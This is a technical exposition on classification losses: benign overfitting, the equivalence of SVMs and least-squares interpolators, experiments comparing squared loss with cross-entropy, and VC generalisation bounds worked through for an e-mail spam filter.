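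Muthukumar and colleagues first noticed the effect in an experiment with 32 evenly spaced points on a line. They flipped 10% of the labels and used 16,384 sine and cosine waves as features, with smaller weights for higher frequencies. The SVM and the interpolator were the same curve when the weights fell slowly enough with frequency, but differed when the weights fell faster. Hsu and colleagues compare two of these fits. In one, the sum of the variances is 21.6 times the largest, and all 32 points are support vectors. In the other, the ratio is 2.2, and 18 points are support vectors. Both ratios are below the number of points, so the theorems for random features do not cover this experiment. The even spacing probably helps the two curves coincide.

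### Survival and contamination

Two losses can select the same classifier even when it predicts poorly, so Muthukumar and colleagues measure its performance on new points under both squared loss and 0-1 loss.

Suppose that the true score depends on a single feature, and let U be that feature scaled to variance 1. The correct label is the sign of U. On a new point, the fitted score is

f = S·U + C·V,

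where V is Gaussian with variance 1 and independent of U. The number S is the survival, the fraction of the true signal that remains in the fit. The number C is the contamination, the standard deviation of everything the fit adds from irrelevant features.

As an estimate of U, the score has squared risk (1 − S)² + C². This is small only if S is close to 1 and C is close to 0. The 0-1 error depends only on the ratio C/S:

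1. The prediction is wrong when f and U have opposite signs.
2. Draw U and V as coordinates in a plane. The true boundary is the line U = 0, and the fitted boundary is the line SU + CV = 0. For positive S, the angle between them is arctan(C/S).
3. The wrong predictions fill the two opposite wedges between these lines. Because U and V are independent Gaussians with equal variance, every direction in the plane is equally likely, so the probability of landing in the wedges is 2 arctan(C/S) divided by 2π.

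Hence

0-1 error = arctan(C/S)/π.

With S = 0.01 and C = 0.001, the ratio C/S is 0.1 and the error is about 3.2%. The squared risk is 0.99² + 0.001² ≈ 0.98, or 98% of the risk of predicting zero everywhere. The squared risk is also about 0.98 when measured against the labels ±1 instead of U.

The bounds from the earlier sections help little here. The simple inequality between 0-1 error and squared risk allows an error of 98%, and the square-root bound allows 99 percentage points. The angle bound ignores the scale of the scores but still allows 61 points, because the ideal score under squared loss, the sign of U, is not linear.

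Multiplying all the weights by 100 would give S = 1 and C = 0.1, and the squared risk against U would fall to 0.01 without changing any predicted label. Almost all of the fit's regression error therefore comes from its scores being too small on new points. On the training points every score is exactly ±1, because each training input contributes to the weights and so raises its own margin, whereas a new point has made no such contribution.

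### How more features can reduce the 0-1 error

Muthukumar and colleagues explain the origin of survival and contamination with features that are identical on the training data. Suppose N irrelevant features equal the true one at every training point but are independent of it on new points. Similarly, high-frequency waves coincide with low-frequency ones when sampled at evenly spaced points, which engineers call aliasing.

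Let the true feature have V₀ times the variance of each irrelevant one. After all the features are scaled to variance 1, the minimum-norm fit chooses a coefficient a for the true feature and b for each irrelevant one, so as to minimise a²/V₀ + Nb² subject to a + Nb = 1. The solution is

a = V₀/(V₀ + N) and b = 1/(V₀ + N).

The survival S is a, and the contamination C is √N·b because independent contributions partly cancel, so C/S = √N/V₀. In the table, V₀ stays at N/100 and all features are assumed to be Gaussian on new points.

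| N | V₀ | Survival | Contamination | Squared risk | 0-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10² | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 25% |
| 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 0.0099 | 0.00099 | 0.98 | 3.2% |
| 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 0.0099 | 0.000099 | 0.98 | 0.3% |

The true feature receives about 1% of the total weight in every row. The other 99% goes to irrelevant features, and their contributions on a new point cancel more completely when more features share that weight.

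### Three regimes

The main theorem on test error concerns Gaussian features with two levels of variance. A small group of favoured features, fewer than n, has V₀ times the variance of the rest, and the true signal lies within that group. The number of features d, the size of the group and V₀ all scale as powers of n. The outcome depends on how V₀ compares with d/n and √(d/n), which match the thresholds in the aliasing example if N = d/n. The last column gives these thresholds, ignoring constants, for n = 529 and d = 12,167, the sizes in one of the paper's experiments.

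| V₀ | Squared risk in regression | Disagreement with the Bayes rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above d/n | tends to 0 | tends to 0 | above 23 |
| Between √(d/n) and d/n | tends to 1 | tends to 0 | 4.8 to 23 |
| Below √(d/n) | tends to 1 | tends to ½ | below 4.8 |

Predicting zero would give a squared risk of 1. In regression the interpolator fits the real-valued true scores, and in classification it fits the labels ±1. Replacing the true scores with their signs multiplies the survival by about √(2/π), or 0.80, and flipping labels with probability ν multiplies it by a further 1 − 2ν. Neither constant prevents C/S from tending to zero, so neither changes the thresholds for classification.

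In the top two rows, a classifier that has memorised every wrong training label still approaches the lowest possible error. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

Hsu and colleagues' condition for the SVM and the interpolator to coincide holds when V₀ is well below d/n, so it covers the bottom two rows. In the top row the two can differ, but a classical margin bound shows that the SVM also classifies well there. The SVM's error therefore tends to zero wherever the interpolator's does. Muthukumar and colleagues criticise classical margin bounds because they exceed 100% once every point is a support vector.

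The solutions coincide most easily when all features have the same variance. But then V₀ = 1 and, when d is much larger than n, both classifiers perform close to chance, so the choice of loss makes no difference.

### Limits of the result

Gaussian features make the spurious part of the score independent of the signal, which the arctan formula requires. Gaussian features also help least squares recover the right direction, as in the single-projection case of the previous section. Muthukumar and colleagues expect their results to extend to independent features with similarly thin tails, but not to kernel methods, where the features can depend on one another in complicated ways. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) later gave conditions under which the two solutions coincide for kernels, though matching solutions do not guarantee a low error.

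The theorem also assumes that the labels come from a linear rule and that the relevant features are among those with high variance. If the signal is in a low-variance feature, that feature has no advantage over the irrelevant ones, and most of the signal is lost. A practitioner can measure the variances of the features but does not know in advance which features are relevant.

The agreement between losses also depends on how the algorithm measures the length of the weight vector. Ardeshir and colleagues conjecture that if it minimises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, a common way to obtain a solution with few non-zero weights, the SVM and the interpolator coincide only at much higher dimensions. Their simulations are consistent with this.

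### Two classes with separate centres

Other work uses a model in which the label is drawn first and determines the centre of the inputs. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) proves that all points become support vectors in such a model if the dimension is high enough. *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification* (2021) extends the equivalence to more than two labels.

In *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) greatly weaken the assumptions about the inputs. In their model x = yμ + z, where μ is a fixed vector and z is random noise, and each training label is wrong with probability η. Earlier proofs needed noise with thin tails and inputs of nearly equal length. Hashimoto and colleagues need only slightly more than a finite variance for the underlying noise variables, along with mild conditions on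 the lengths. Their proof relies mainly on the noise vectors being nearly orthogonal. However, their conditions require more dimensions. When the noise is uncorrelated with equal variance and finite fourth moments, their condition for near-orthogonality already requires d to be of order n².

They also show where benign overfitting stops. For Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction, a fixed η above zero and d far above n², the error approaches η if and only if L, the length of μ, is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4). This agrees with the threshold for classification in the two-level model, because the mean square of the inputs in the direction of μ is 1 + L², and L² exceeds √(d/n) exactly when L exceeds (d/n)^(1/4).

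Wrong labels have a cost that a stronger signal cannot remove. Ignoring constants, the bound on the excess error is

ηn/d + 1/L² + d/(nL⁴).

The first term comes from fitting the wrong labels and does not depend on L. With n = 1,000, d = 10 million and η = 0.1, the bound is about 0.0002 at L = 100 and 0.00001 at L = 1,000. At L = 1,000, the first term makes up most of the bound, which would be about 0.000001 without wrong labels. Hashimoto and colleagues prove lower bounds that show the same change of behaviour, so the change is not an artefact of how the upper bound is proved.

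A very strong signal can also make the SVM and least squares differ when the labels are clean. The interpolator trained on the other points then gives an omitted point a margin close to 1, and random variation pushes some of these margins above 1. Least squares must bring them back to exactly 1, while the SVM allows any margin of at least 1. With noisy labels, the margin of a correctly labelled omitted point is closer to 1 − 2η, so random variation is less likely to push it above 1. Hashimoto and colleagues use a separate geometric argument to show that the SVM still has a low error in the clean, strong-signal case.

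Their detailed results, like those of Muthukumar and colleagues, are for classifiers without a constant term. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) adds one and finds that overfitting can still be benign, but under extra conditions on the dimension that are most restrictive when labels are noisy.

### Most perfect fits are worse than the trained one

Many weight vectors classify the training set perfectly, but Chen and El Alaoui (2026) show in *How abundant are good interpolators?* that most of them do not do well on new points when the signal is weak, so it matters which one training finds. They consider all linear rules that classify every training point correctly, whatever the margins. Their theorem covers two Gaussian classes and a logistic model, with n/d held at a small constant and a signal strength that does not grow with the dimension. In these settings,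 all but an exponentially small fraction of the rules have almost the same error.

Gradient descent on logistic loss does better than this typical rule, and so does a convex program that maximises the average margin while classifying every training point correctly. Chen and El Alaoui compared both methods with the theoretical value for a typical rule, using 3,000 features and 20 simulated data sets per setting. Both methods did better at every ratio of points to features they tried, up to one point per feature.

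For two Gaussian classes with centres at distance 1 from the origin, noise of variance 1 and n/d = 0.01, their equations imply that a typical rule that fits the training data perfectly errs on about 49.7% of new points. The minimum-norm interpolator is close to a multiple of the average of yx, which errs on about 46%. The true direction would err on 16%. The trained classifier is therefore better than almost all other perfect fits but still poor, because there are too few points to estimate the direction well.

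Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney argued in 2021 that good classifiers are abundant among perfect fits. Chen and El Alaoui trace the disagreement to an assumption in that analysis that holds only if the distance between the classes grows with the dimension. A typical perfect fit is good when the classes are that far apart, but when they are closer, low error depends on the training algorithm's tendency to find short weight vectors. Gradient descent has this tendency under both squared and logistic loss.

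## What experiments comparing the losses have found

The three views of the loss gap rest mainly on theory and constructed examples. Researchers study what usually happens in practice by training the same model on the same data with two different losses and comparing test accuracy, the share of held-out points that each version classifies correctly.

### Squared loss against hinge loss

In a 2002 MIT doctoral thesis, *Everything old is new again*, Rifkin compared support vector machines (SVMs) with regularised least squares. Both are kernel methods that look for a function with a small average training loss and a small norm. They differ only in that the SVM uses hinge loss and regularised least squares uses squared loss. Rifkin found their performance "essentially equivalent" on both toy and real-world problems, although most researchers around 2000 expected SVMs to classify much better than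 least squares. *SVM vs regularized least squares classification* (2004) reports virtually identical performance on another collection of data sets.

Rifkin concluded that the choice between the two should depend on how much computing each requires. Regularised least squares requires solving one system of linear equations, while the SVM needs a more complicated solver but usually stores only some of the training points. For the 100,000 messages of the running example, the least-squares system has 11 equations without a kernel and 100,000 with one, in which case its matrix has 10 billion entries.

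For tasks with more than two labels, Rifkin recommends training one classifier per label to separate that label from all the others, then predicting the label whose classifier gives the highest score. Neural networks trained with squared loss work in much the same way, except that one network produces all the scores.

### Squared loss against cross-entropy

Cross-entropy has since become the standard loss for neural classifiers. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared it with squared loss on 14 data sets, using networks that were standard at the time:

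- The text tasks included judging whether two sentences mean the same, whether a film review is positive, and which of 20 tags fits a programming question. The models included BERT, a pretrained language model, and older recurrent networks.
- The speech tasks used three collections of recordings. The measure was the error rate in the transcribed words, characters or speech sounds.
- The image tasks were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels.

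Each result is an average over five runs with different random starting weights. Hui and Belkin report that squared loss did at least as well as cross-entropy in 22 of 28 tasks. Their tables contain 27 comparisons if ImageNet's secondary measure, whether the right label is among the top five, is left out:

| Area | Squared loss ahead | Tied | Cross-entropy ahead | Largest lead for squared loss | Largest lead for cross-entropy |
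|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 9 | 3 | 2 | 3.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Speech | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 point | 0.2 points |
| Images | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 5 | | |

Most of the differences are small. The gap is at most 0.2 percentage points in 14 of the 27 comparisons and more than one point in only three. On the film reviews, squared loss leads by 0.1 points, which is about two of the 1,800 test sentences and less than the typical variation between runs.

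The comparisons also overlap. The sentence-pair data set MRPC appears three times, with different models, and accounts for two of the three gaps larger than one point. The word and character error rates on one speech data set come from the same trained model. The results therefore show that squared loss was competitive, but the count of 17 wins to 5 overstates the evidence that it was better.

### What Hui and Belkin changed

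A network produces one score for each of the C labels. Squared loss pushes the correct label's score towards 1 and the others towards 0. Hui and Belkin made two changes to the usual training procedure.

First, they removed the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, because it seemed to hinder training with squared loss. A calculation in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) suggests why. In a simplified model, applying squared loss after a softmax multiplies the speed of learning under cross-entropy by

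C/(C − 1) × p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the model currently gives the correct label. At the start p = 1/C, so this factor is also 1/C. With 1,000 labels, learning begins a thousand times more slowly.

Second, they rescaled the loss for most tasks with 42 or more labels. If f_c is the score of the correct label, the rescaled loss is

(1/C) × (k(f_c − M)² + the sum of the other scores squared).

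Ordinary squared loss has k = M = 1. The ImageNet experiments used k = 15 and M = 30. When all the scores are near zero, these values make the gradient that raises the correct class's score kM = 450 times as large as with the ordinary loss.

After rescaling, the most probable label still has the highest score if the network can give every input its ideal scores. The ideal score for a label with probability p is kpM/(kp + 1 − p), which increases with p. The constant M only multiplies the ideal scores, and a network can do the same by enlarging the weights of its last layer. The benefit of M therefore probably comes from faster training rather than from a better target.

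Hui and Belkin did not rescale the loss for enwik8, a text task with 204 labels. Squared loss was 0.8 points behind cross-entropy on this task, its largest deficit outside the image tasks.

### Whether the tuning was equal

Hui and Belkin took the network designs and most training settings from earlier work that had optimised them for cross-entropy. This favours cross-entropy, and they expect further tuning to improve the results for squared loss.

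However, squared loss sometimes had its own learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In all three MRPC comparisons, this was 2 to 2.5 times the rate for cross-entropy, which may explain some of squared loss's leads of 1.7, 0.8 and 3.8 points. Hui and Belkin also trained for longer with squared loss on some tasks. When they gave both losses the same number of passes through the data, squared loss was ahead in 15 comparisons, tied in 5 and behind in 7.

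Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50, an image network, on ImageNet with nine losses or variants of cross-entropy. They tuned each loss's parameters and stopping point separately on about 50,000 training images they had set aside, and then trained eight final models per loss.

Squared loss reached 77.2% accuracy and ordinary cross-entropy 77.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other seven alternatives reached between 77.5% and 77.9%, all significantly better than ordinary cross-entropy. One of them, sigmoid cross-entropy, applies logistic loss to each label separately, much as squared loss treats each score separately. It has no parameters of its own to tune and reached 77.9%, 0.7 points above squared loss.

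Even in this comparison, the two losses were not tuned quite equally, because squared loss has several parameters of its own and ordinary cross-entropy has none. Kornblith and colleagues searched so many combinations for squared loss that they ran each only once instead of three times. They settled on k = 9 and M = 60, which worked better than Hui and Belkin's values.

They also trained Inception v3, another image network, with the settings they had chosen for ResNet-50. Squared loss reached 77.7% and cross-entropy 78.6%. Hui and Belkin had found a larger gap with EfficientNet, a third image network, where squared loss reached 74.6% and cross-entropy 77.0%. Squared loss may need separate tuning for each network, but neither study tested this directly.

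Networks trained with squared loss and cross-entropy reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, but their features were not equally useful. Kornblith and colleagues kept the trained networks fixed and fitted a new linear classifier to the outputs of their second-to-last layer. On a data set of car models, accuracy was 15.3% with the squared-loss features and 60.3% with the cross-entropy features. After further training of the whole network on the car images, accuracy was 91.4% for squared loss and 91.3% for cross-entropy.

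### Later and newer comparisons

*Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) extended the comparison while testing a new loss, which adds cross-entropy to the average squared score of the wrong labels. By their count, the new loss was best or tied for best in 24 of 34 tasks. Most of the tasks came from the 2020 study. In the six pairs of network and dataset that they added, cross-entropy beat squared loss every time, by 0.1 to 1.9 points.

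They also trained a small neural network on 121 tabular data sets, most with at most 5,000 examples. They used the same training settings for every data set and loss, with M = 5 for squared loss. Cross-entropy was more accurate on 56 data sets, squared loss was more accurate on 53, and the two tied on 12. The difference was at most one point on 88 data sets. The largest leads were 11.6 points for squared loss, on a data set with 24 examples, and 10.4 points for cross-entropy, on a data set with 10.

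This evidence is several years old, and newer direct comparisons are hard to find. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), a theoretical paper on networks trained with squared loss, still relies on Hui and Belkin for empirical support. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) compares two forms of cross-entropy with each other. Mohri and Zhong's recent experiments with linear-core losses also used cross-entropy as the baseline.

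There is least evidence for large language models, which choose each word or part of a word from tens of thousands of options or more. Hui and Belkin's tasks had at most 1,000 labels, and BERT is very small by current standards. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which Shao and colleagues trained language models with the Brier score, which is squared loss applied to predicted probabilities. Language models can therefore be trained this way, but this does not show how accurate they would be at the largest scale compared with models trained with cross-entropy.

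### Errors on the training points

Equal test accuracy does not mean that squared loss minimises the 0-1 error. The ImageNet results illustrate this, because the studies also report accuracy on the training images:

| Network and study | Loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Hui and Belkin | Squared | 77.7% | 76.2% | 1.5 points |
| | Cross-entropy | 80.5% | 76.1% | 4.4 points |
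| ResNet-50, Kornblith and colleagues | Squared | 91.7% | 77.2% | 14.5 points |
| | Cross-entropy | 93.6% | 77.0% | 16.6 points |
| EfficientNet, Hui and Belkin | Squared | 75.1% | 74.6% | 0.5 points |
| | Cross-entropy | 81.4% | 77.0% | 4.4 points |

In all three pairs, the network trained with squared loss misclassified more training images than the same network trained with cross-entropy. Training with squared loss therefore did not find the weights that minimise the 0-1 error on the training set. Accuracy fell less from training to test with squared loss for both ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, but this made up for the extra training errors only with ResNet-50.

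On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network classified every training image correctly with either loss, but its test accuracy was slightly lower with squared loss (95.9%) than with cross-entropy (96.3%). The theorem that squared loss and hinge loss select the same classifier does not apply here, because it concerns linear models with fixed features, and this network learns its features during training.

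### Small linear models

None of the more than 150 comparisons with neural networks produced a result like those in the worst-case constructions for linear rules, so such data are evidently not typical of these benchmarks. But the comparisons are weak evidence about small linear models, because a neural network can use a nonlinear score to fit distant points and so avoid the compromise that caused least squares to fail in the four-point example.

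Hui and colleagues give an example in two dimensions, where the two classes form interlocking spirals that no straight line can separate. A small network trained with either loss classified all 1,000 training points correctly. Its test accuracy was 99.8% with squared loss and 99.7% with cross-entropy.

The data set closest to the running example is spambase, a collection of e-mails labelled as spam or not. Accuracy on it was 95.4% with cross-entropy and 95.0% with squared loss. But the experiment used a network with three hidden layers of 64, 128 and 64 units. With ten input features and two outputs, that network would have about 17,400 parameters, compared with 11 for the firm's filter. A few messages with extreme feature values could shift the filter's boundary without having a similar effect on the network.

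The older evidence on small models is also less favourable to squared loss. Kline and Berardi (2005), one of the earlier studies that Hui and Belkin review, used networks with at most five units per layer to estimate label probabilities, and argued that cross-entropy performed better. The firm can check its own case with little effort by fitting a second linear filter with hinge loss and comparing the two filters' mistakes on messages that were not used to train either one.

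## From training points to unseen points: counting errors directly

The firm's filter gets at most 2% of its training messages wrong, but the firm wants an upper limit on the filter's error on future messages. Hajek and Raginsky (2019) distinguish two kinds of guarantee in their lecture notes, *Statistical Learning Theory*. A certificate is an upper limit, computed from the training data, on the error of the classifier one has. A comparison guarantees that the classifier is nearly as good as the best one in its class. The choice of training loss matters for the comparison but not for the certificate.

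### Certifying a classifier and competing with the best

Let err(h) be the 0-1 error of a classifier h on the population, and err_S(h) its 0-1 error on the training points. Both guarantees rely on uniform convergence, which means that with high probability a single ε bounds the gap between err(h) and err_S(h) for every linear classifier h at once.

The certificate follows because err(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ε for every linear h, including the one that least squares picks. It would also hold if the firm had minimised hinge loss or chosen the weights by hand. The firm only has to count the filter's mistakes on the training messages.

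For the comparison, let ĥ be the linear classifier with the fewest training errors and h* the one with the lowest population error. Then:

1. err(ĥ) ≤ err_S(ĥ) + ε, by uniform convergence.
2. err_S(ĥ) ≤ err_S(h*), because ĥ has the fewest training errors.
3. err_S(h*) ≤ err(h*) + ε, by uniform convergence again.

Together these give err(ĥ) ≤ err(h*) + 2ε. If ĥ minimises squared loss instead, step 2 fails, because ĥ can make more training errors than h*. More data does not fix this. In the four-point example, ε goes to zero as the sample grows, but least squares still gets one point in four wrong.

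A low certified error can partly make up for this. Error cannot fall below zero, so if the firm can certify that its filter's error is at most 5%, no other linear filter can be better by more than 5 percentage points.

Recent work has settled how close any algorithm can get to the best classifier in the class. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, review the known lower bounds, which are of order √(err(h*)·d/n) and d/n for a class of complexity d. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) constructs a learner that matches them up to constants, whatever the error of the best classifier. If the best linear filter misclassifies 1% of messages, the first expression is about 0.1 percentage points for d = 11 and n = 100,000. This result concerns the number of training points and does not remove the computational obstacles to minimising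 the 0-1 error.

### Why a bound for one classifier is not enough

For a classifier fixed before anyone sees the data, each training point is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with probability err(h). Hoeffding's inequality then gives

P(err(h) − err_S(h) > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

At 95% confidence, the allowance ε is √(ln 20/(2n)), or 0.0039 for 100,000 messages. The firm can't add this to the filter's 2% to get a limit of 2.4%, because the algorithm chose the filter for doing well on these same messages. The filter's mistakes on them therefore no longer behave like tosses of a coin with bias err(h).

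The inequality can fail badly. Suppose the labels of 100 messages are fair coin tosses, so that every rule errs on 50% of the population. Take 1,000 rules whose predictions are also coin tosses. With n = 100 the allowance is 0.122, so a rule with 37 or fewer mistakes gets a limit below its true error rate of 50%. A single rule has only a 0.6% chance of making so few mistakes, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is 99.8%. An algorithm that minimises training errors will pick such a rule if there is one. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) therefore adds a uniform bound to a set of simpler ones, to account for fitting and evaluating a classifier on the same sample.

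When there are finitely many candidates, a union bound solves this problem by adding up their failure probabilities. Hajek and Raginsky show that for M candidates, the probability that any of them has training and population errors more than ε apart is at most 2M·e^(−2nε²). For the 1,000 rules, the allowance rises to 0.23, so the upper limit on the population error of a rule with 37 mistakes is 60%. But there are infinitely many linear classifiers, so for them the sum would be infinite.

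### A bound for all linear classifiers at once

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, found a way to replace the infinite class with a finite one. The proof has four steps:

1. Draw a second, imaginary sample of n points from the same population. Suppose some classifier h has training and population errors more than ε apart. The second sample played no part in the choice of h, so by Chebyshev's inequality its error there is within ε/2 of err(h) with probability at least ½, provided n ≥ 2/ε². Its errors on the two samples then differ by more than ε/2. The probability that such an h exists is therefore at most twice the probability that some classifier's errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2.
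2. Pair each training point with an imaginary one, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether the two swap places. All 2n points are independent draws from the same population, so swapping changes no probabilities. Now hold the 2n points fixed and let only the coins vary. For one classifier, the difference between the two error rates is a sum of n independent terms, each between −1/n and 1/n and with mean zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sum is more than ε/2 from zero with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/8).
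3. Two classifiers that give the same labels to all 2n points have the same errors, however the coins fall. It is therefore enough to consider one classifier for each possible labelling. Let G(2n) be the largest number of labellings that linear classifiers can produce on any 2n points.
4. Apply the union bound to these labellings, then multiply by the factor of two from step 1.

The result is

P(some linear classifier has |err(h) − err_S(h)| > ε) ≤ 4G(2n)·e^(−nε²/8).

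Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the standard form, which also appears in the lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every linear classifier satisfies

err(h) ≤ err_S(h) + √((8/n) ln(4G(2n)/δ)).

Vapnik and Chervonenkis average over all orderings of the 2n points instead of swapping pairs, and get the same constants. The second sample exists only in the proof, so the firm never has to collect it. Counting labellings of the training points alone would not be enough, because classifiers that agree on every training point can still have different population errors.

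### VC dimension

The bound is useful only if G(2n) is much smaller than 2^(2n), the number of all possible labellings. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way, for at least one placement of the points. With one measured feature, a linear classifier is a threshold on a line. It can label two points in all four ways, but it cannot label three points +1, −1, +1 in order, so the VC dimension is 2. With two features the VC dimension is 3. For example, a straight line cannot separate the four corners of a square if one diagonal pair is labelled +1 and the other −1.

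In general, the VC dimension of linear classifiers equals the number of parameters p, including the constant. Any p + 1 input vectors with p entries are linearly dependent, so there are numbers v₁, …, v_{p+1}, not all zero, with

v₁f(x₁) + … + v_{p+1}f(x_{p+1}) = 0

for every linear f. If some f gave each point with a non-zero vᵢ a score of the same sign as vᵢ, this sum would be positive, so no linear classifier can produce that labelling. This equality between VC dimension and the number of parameters is special to such classes. Hajek and Raginsky note that the rules given by the sign of sin(θx), which have the single parameter θ, have infinite VC dimension.

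By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with VC dimension V can label N points in at most (N + 1)^V ways. For the filter, V = 11 and N = 2n = 200,000, so the class can produce at most about 2 × 10⁵⁸ of the roughly 10⁶⁰²⁰⁶ conceivable labellings. For fixed V, the bound on labellings grows polynomially with n while the factor e^(−nε²/8) shrinks exponentially, so the allowance goes to zero as n grows.

### Any linear rule, however chosen

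Devroye and Wagner (1976) applied this theorem to linear classification in *A Distribution-Free Performance Bound in Error Estimation*. They bounded the difference between training error and population error for any linear rule, regardless of the input distribution or how the weights were chosen. The result therefore covers least squares, even though nobody had yet bounded how far its 0-1 error could be from the lowest possible.

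They treat the two labels separately. If nᵢ training points have label i and there are d measured features, the probability that the two error rates on that label differ by ε or more is at most

4(1 + (2nᵢ)^d)·e^(−nᵢε²/8).

This is useful when one kind of mistake matters more than another. The allowance for the error rate on important messages is 0.138 if half of the firm's messages are important, but rises to 0.39 if only 5,000 are.

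Devroye and Wagner extend the bound to features computed by a formula, such as products of the original measurements, by replacing d with the number of computed features. The formula must be chosen before seeing the training data. If the firm used the training messages to select its ten features from 1,000 candidates, the union bound would have to cover all 2.6 × 10²³ possible selections. In the standard form, this would raise the filter's allowance from 0.105 to 0.124.

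### The limit for the e-mail filter

With n = 100,000, 11 parameters and δ = 0.05, the allowance is

√((8/n) ln(4(2n + 1)¹¹/0.05)) = √(0.00008 × 138.6) ≈ 0.105.

The filter misclassifies at most 2% of the training messages, so with 95% confidence its error on the population is at most about 12.5%. If the firm counts fewer than 2,000 mistakes on the training messages, this limit falls accordingly.

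Much of the allowance comes from the method of proof. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, for example, there are at most 2³⁵² different filters. The union bound for a finite class then gives an allowance of only 0.035, without using a second sample.

In *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021) point out that most research has improved the rate of such bounds rather than their constants. They change the proof by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the exact probability that so few of the mistakes fall in the training sample, and by allowing the imaginary sample to be larger than the real one. Making it about four times as large works well when the training error is low. The table applies their bound and three older ones to the filter, assuming a training error of 2%.

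| Bound | Limit on the filter's population error |
|---|---|
| Standard form above | 12.5% |
| Vapnik's later version, with better constants | 5.5% |
| Vapnik's relative bound, which tightens when training errors are few | 3.3% |
| Leboeuf and colleagues, with an imaginary sample of 400,000 | 2.9% |

For 2,000 training points, a VC dimension of 50 and no training errors, Leboeuf and colleagues report that their bound gives a limit of 16.5%, compared with 37.0% for Vapnik's later version and 54.7% for the relative one. The relative bound does worse here because its larger constants matter more in small samples. *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem* (2026) also improves the constants, by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a normal approximation that has an explicit error term.

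Improving the rate instead can make the limit worse at realistic sample sizes. Chaining removes the logarithm of n from the allowance, but Leboeuf and colleagues calculate that one chaining bound is tighter than Vapnik's only once n reaches around 10³³⁵ times the VC dimension. For the filter, this chaining bound gives a limit of 57%.

For classifiers with few training errors, the logarithm cannot be removed from a uniform bound. Kontorovich and Larsen prove that with two or more features and a constant, there are populations on which some linear classifier makes no training errors but has a population error of order d ln(n/d)/n. The exception is a classifier with two features and no constant. If a classifier of this kind generates the labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier of the same kind that makes no training errors has a population error of at most ln(2/δ)/n.

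### When parameters approach the number of points

The allowance grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. The table keeps n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Parameters | Allowance, standard form | Allowance, Vapnik's later version |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.105 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 0.63 |
| 50,000 | 7.0 | 1.09 |

An allowance of 1 or more gives no information, because no error rate exceeds 100%. The allowance reaches 1 at 1,024 parameters in the standard form and at about 37,000 in the later version.

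Better constants cannot help much once a linear classifier has at least as many parameters as there are training points. Suppose each label is a fair coin toss, so that every classifier has a population error of 0.5. A linear classifier with that many parameters can generally still fit every training label, which makes its training error 0. A bound that covers every linear classifier and every population must therefore allow a gap of at least 0.5 between the two errors.

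When no inputs line up in special ways, linear classifiers with p parameters can produce exactly half of all labellings of 2p points. With 50,000 parameters and 100,000 coin-toss labels, there is a 50% chance that some linear classifier fits them all, and a bound with 95% confidence has to allow for that. *Structure-aware error bounds for linear classification with the zero-one loss* (Kabán and Durrant, 2017) states that, without further assumptions, the gap is of order √(d/n) for d features and n points, up to logarithmic factors, so n has to be at least of order d.

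A classifier can perform well even when its bound is empty. Muthukumar and colleagues showed that the minimum-norm interpolator can be nearly optimal on new points or hardly better than chance. A bound based only on the number of training errors and the number of parameters gives the same limit in both cases. Margin bounds also use the sizes of the scores, so they can give different limits for some classifiers with the same number of training errors.

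### Comparison with a held-out test set

Hoeffding's inequality does apply if the firm tests its finished filter on fresh messages. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the short proof. The test points are independent of the training points, so one can treat the trained classifier as fixed and apply the inequality to the test points alone. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) stresses that the learner must commit to a classifier before seeing the test examples. The bound otherwise assumes only that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution.

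With 100,000 test messages the allowance is 0.0039, about one twenty-seventh of the 0.105 from the standard form. The quantities under the two square roots differ by a factor of about 740. Covering every labelling instead of one classifier contributes a factor of 46, and the proof's use of a second sample contributes a factor of 16. If the filter also gets 2% of the test messages wrong, the limit on its population error is 2.4%.

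Langford recommends replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the exact binomial distribution, which lowers this limit to about 2.07%. He also warns against the common practice of adding two standard errors to the observed error rate. If a classifier makes no mistakes on the test set, its estimated standard error is zero, so this practice would put its population error at zero. The exact method gives a limit of about 3/m in this case, where m is the number of test points.

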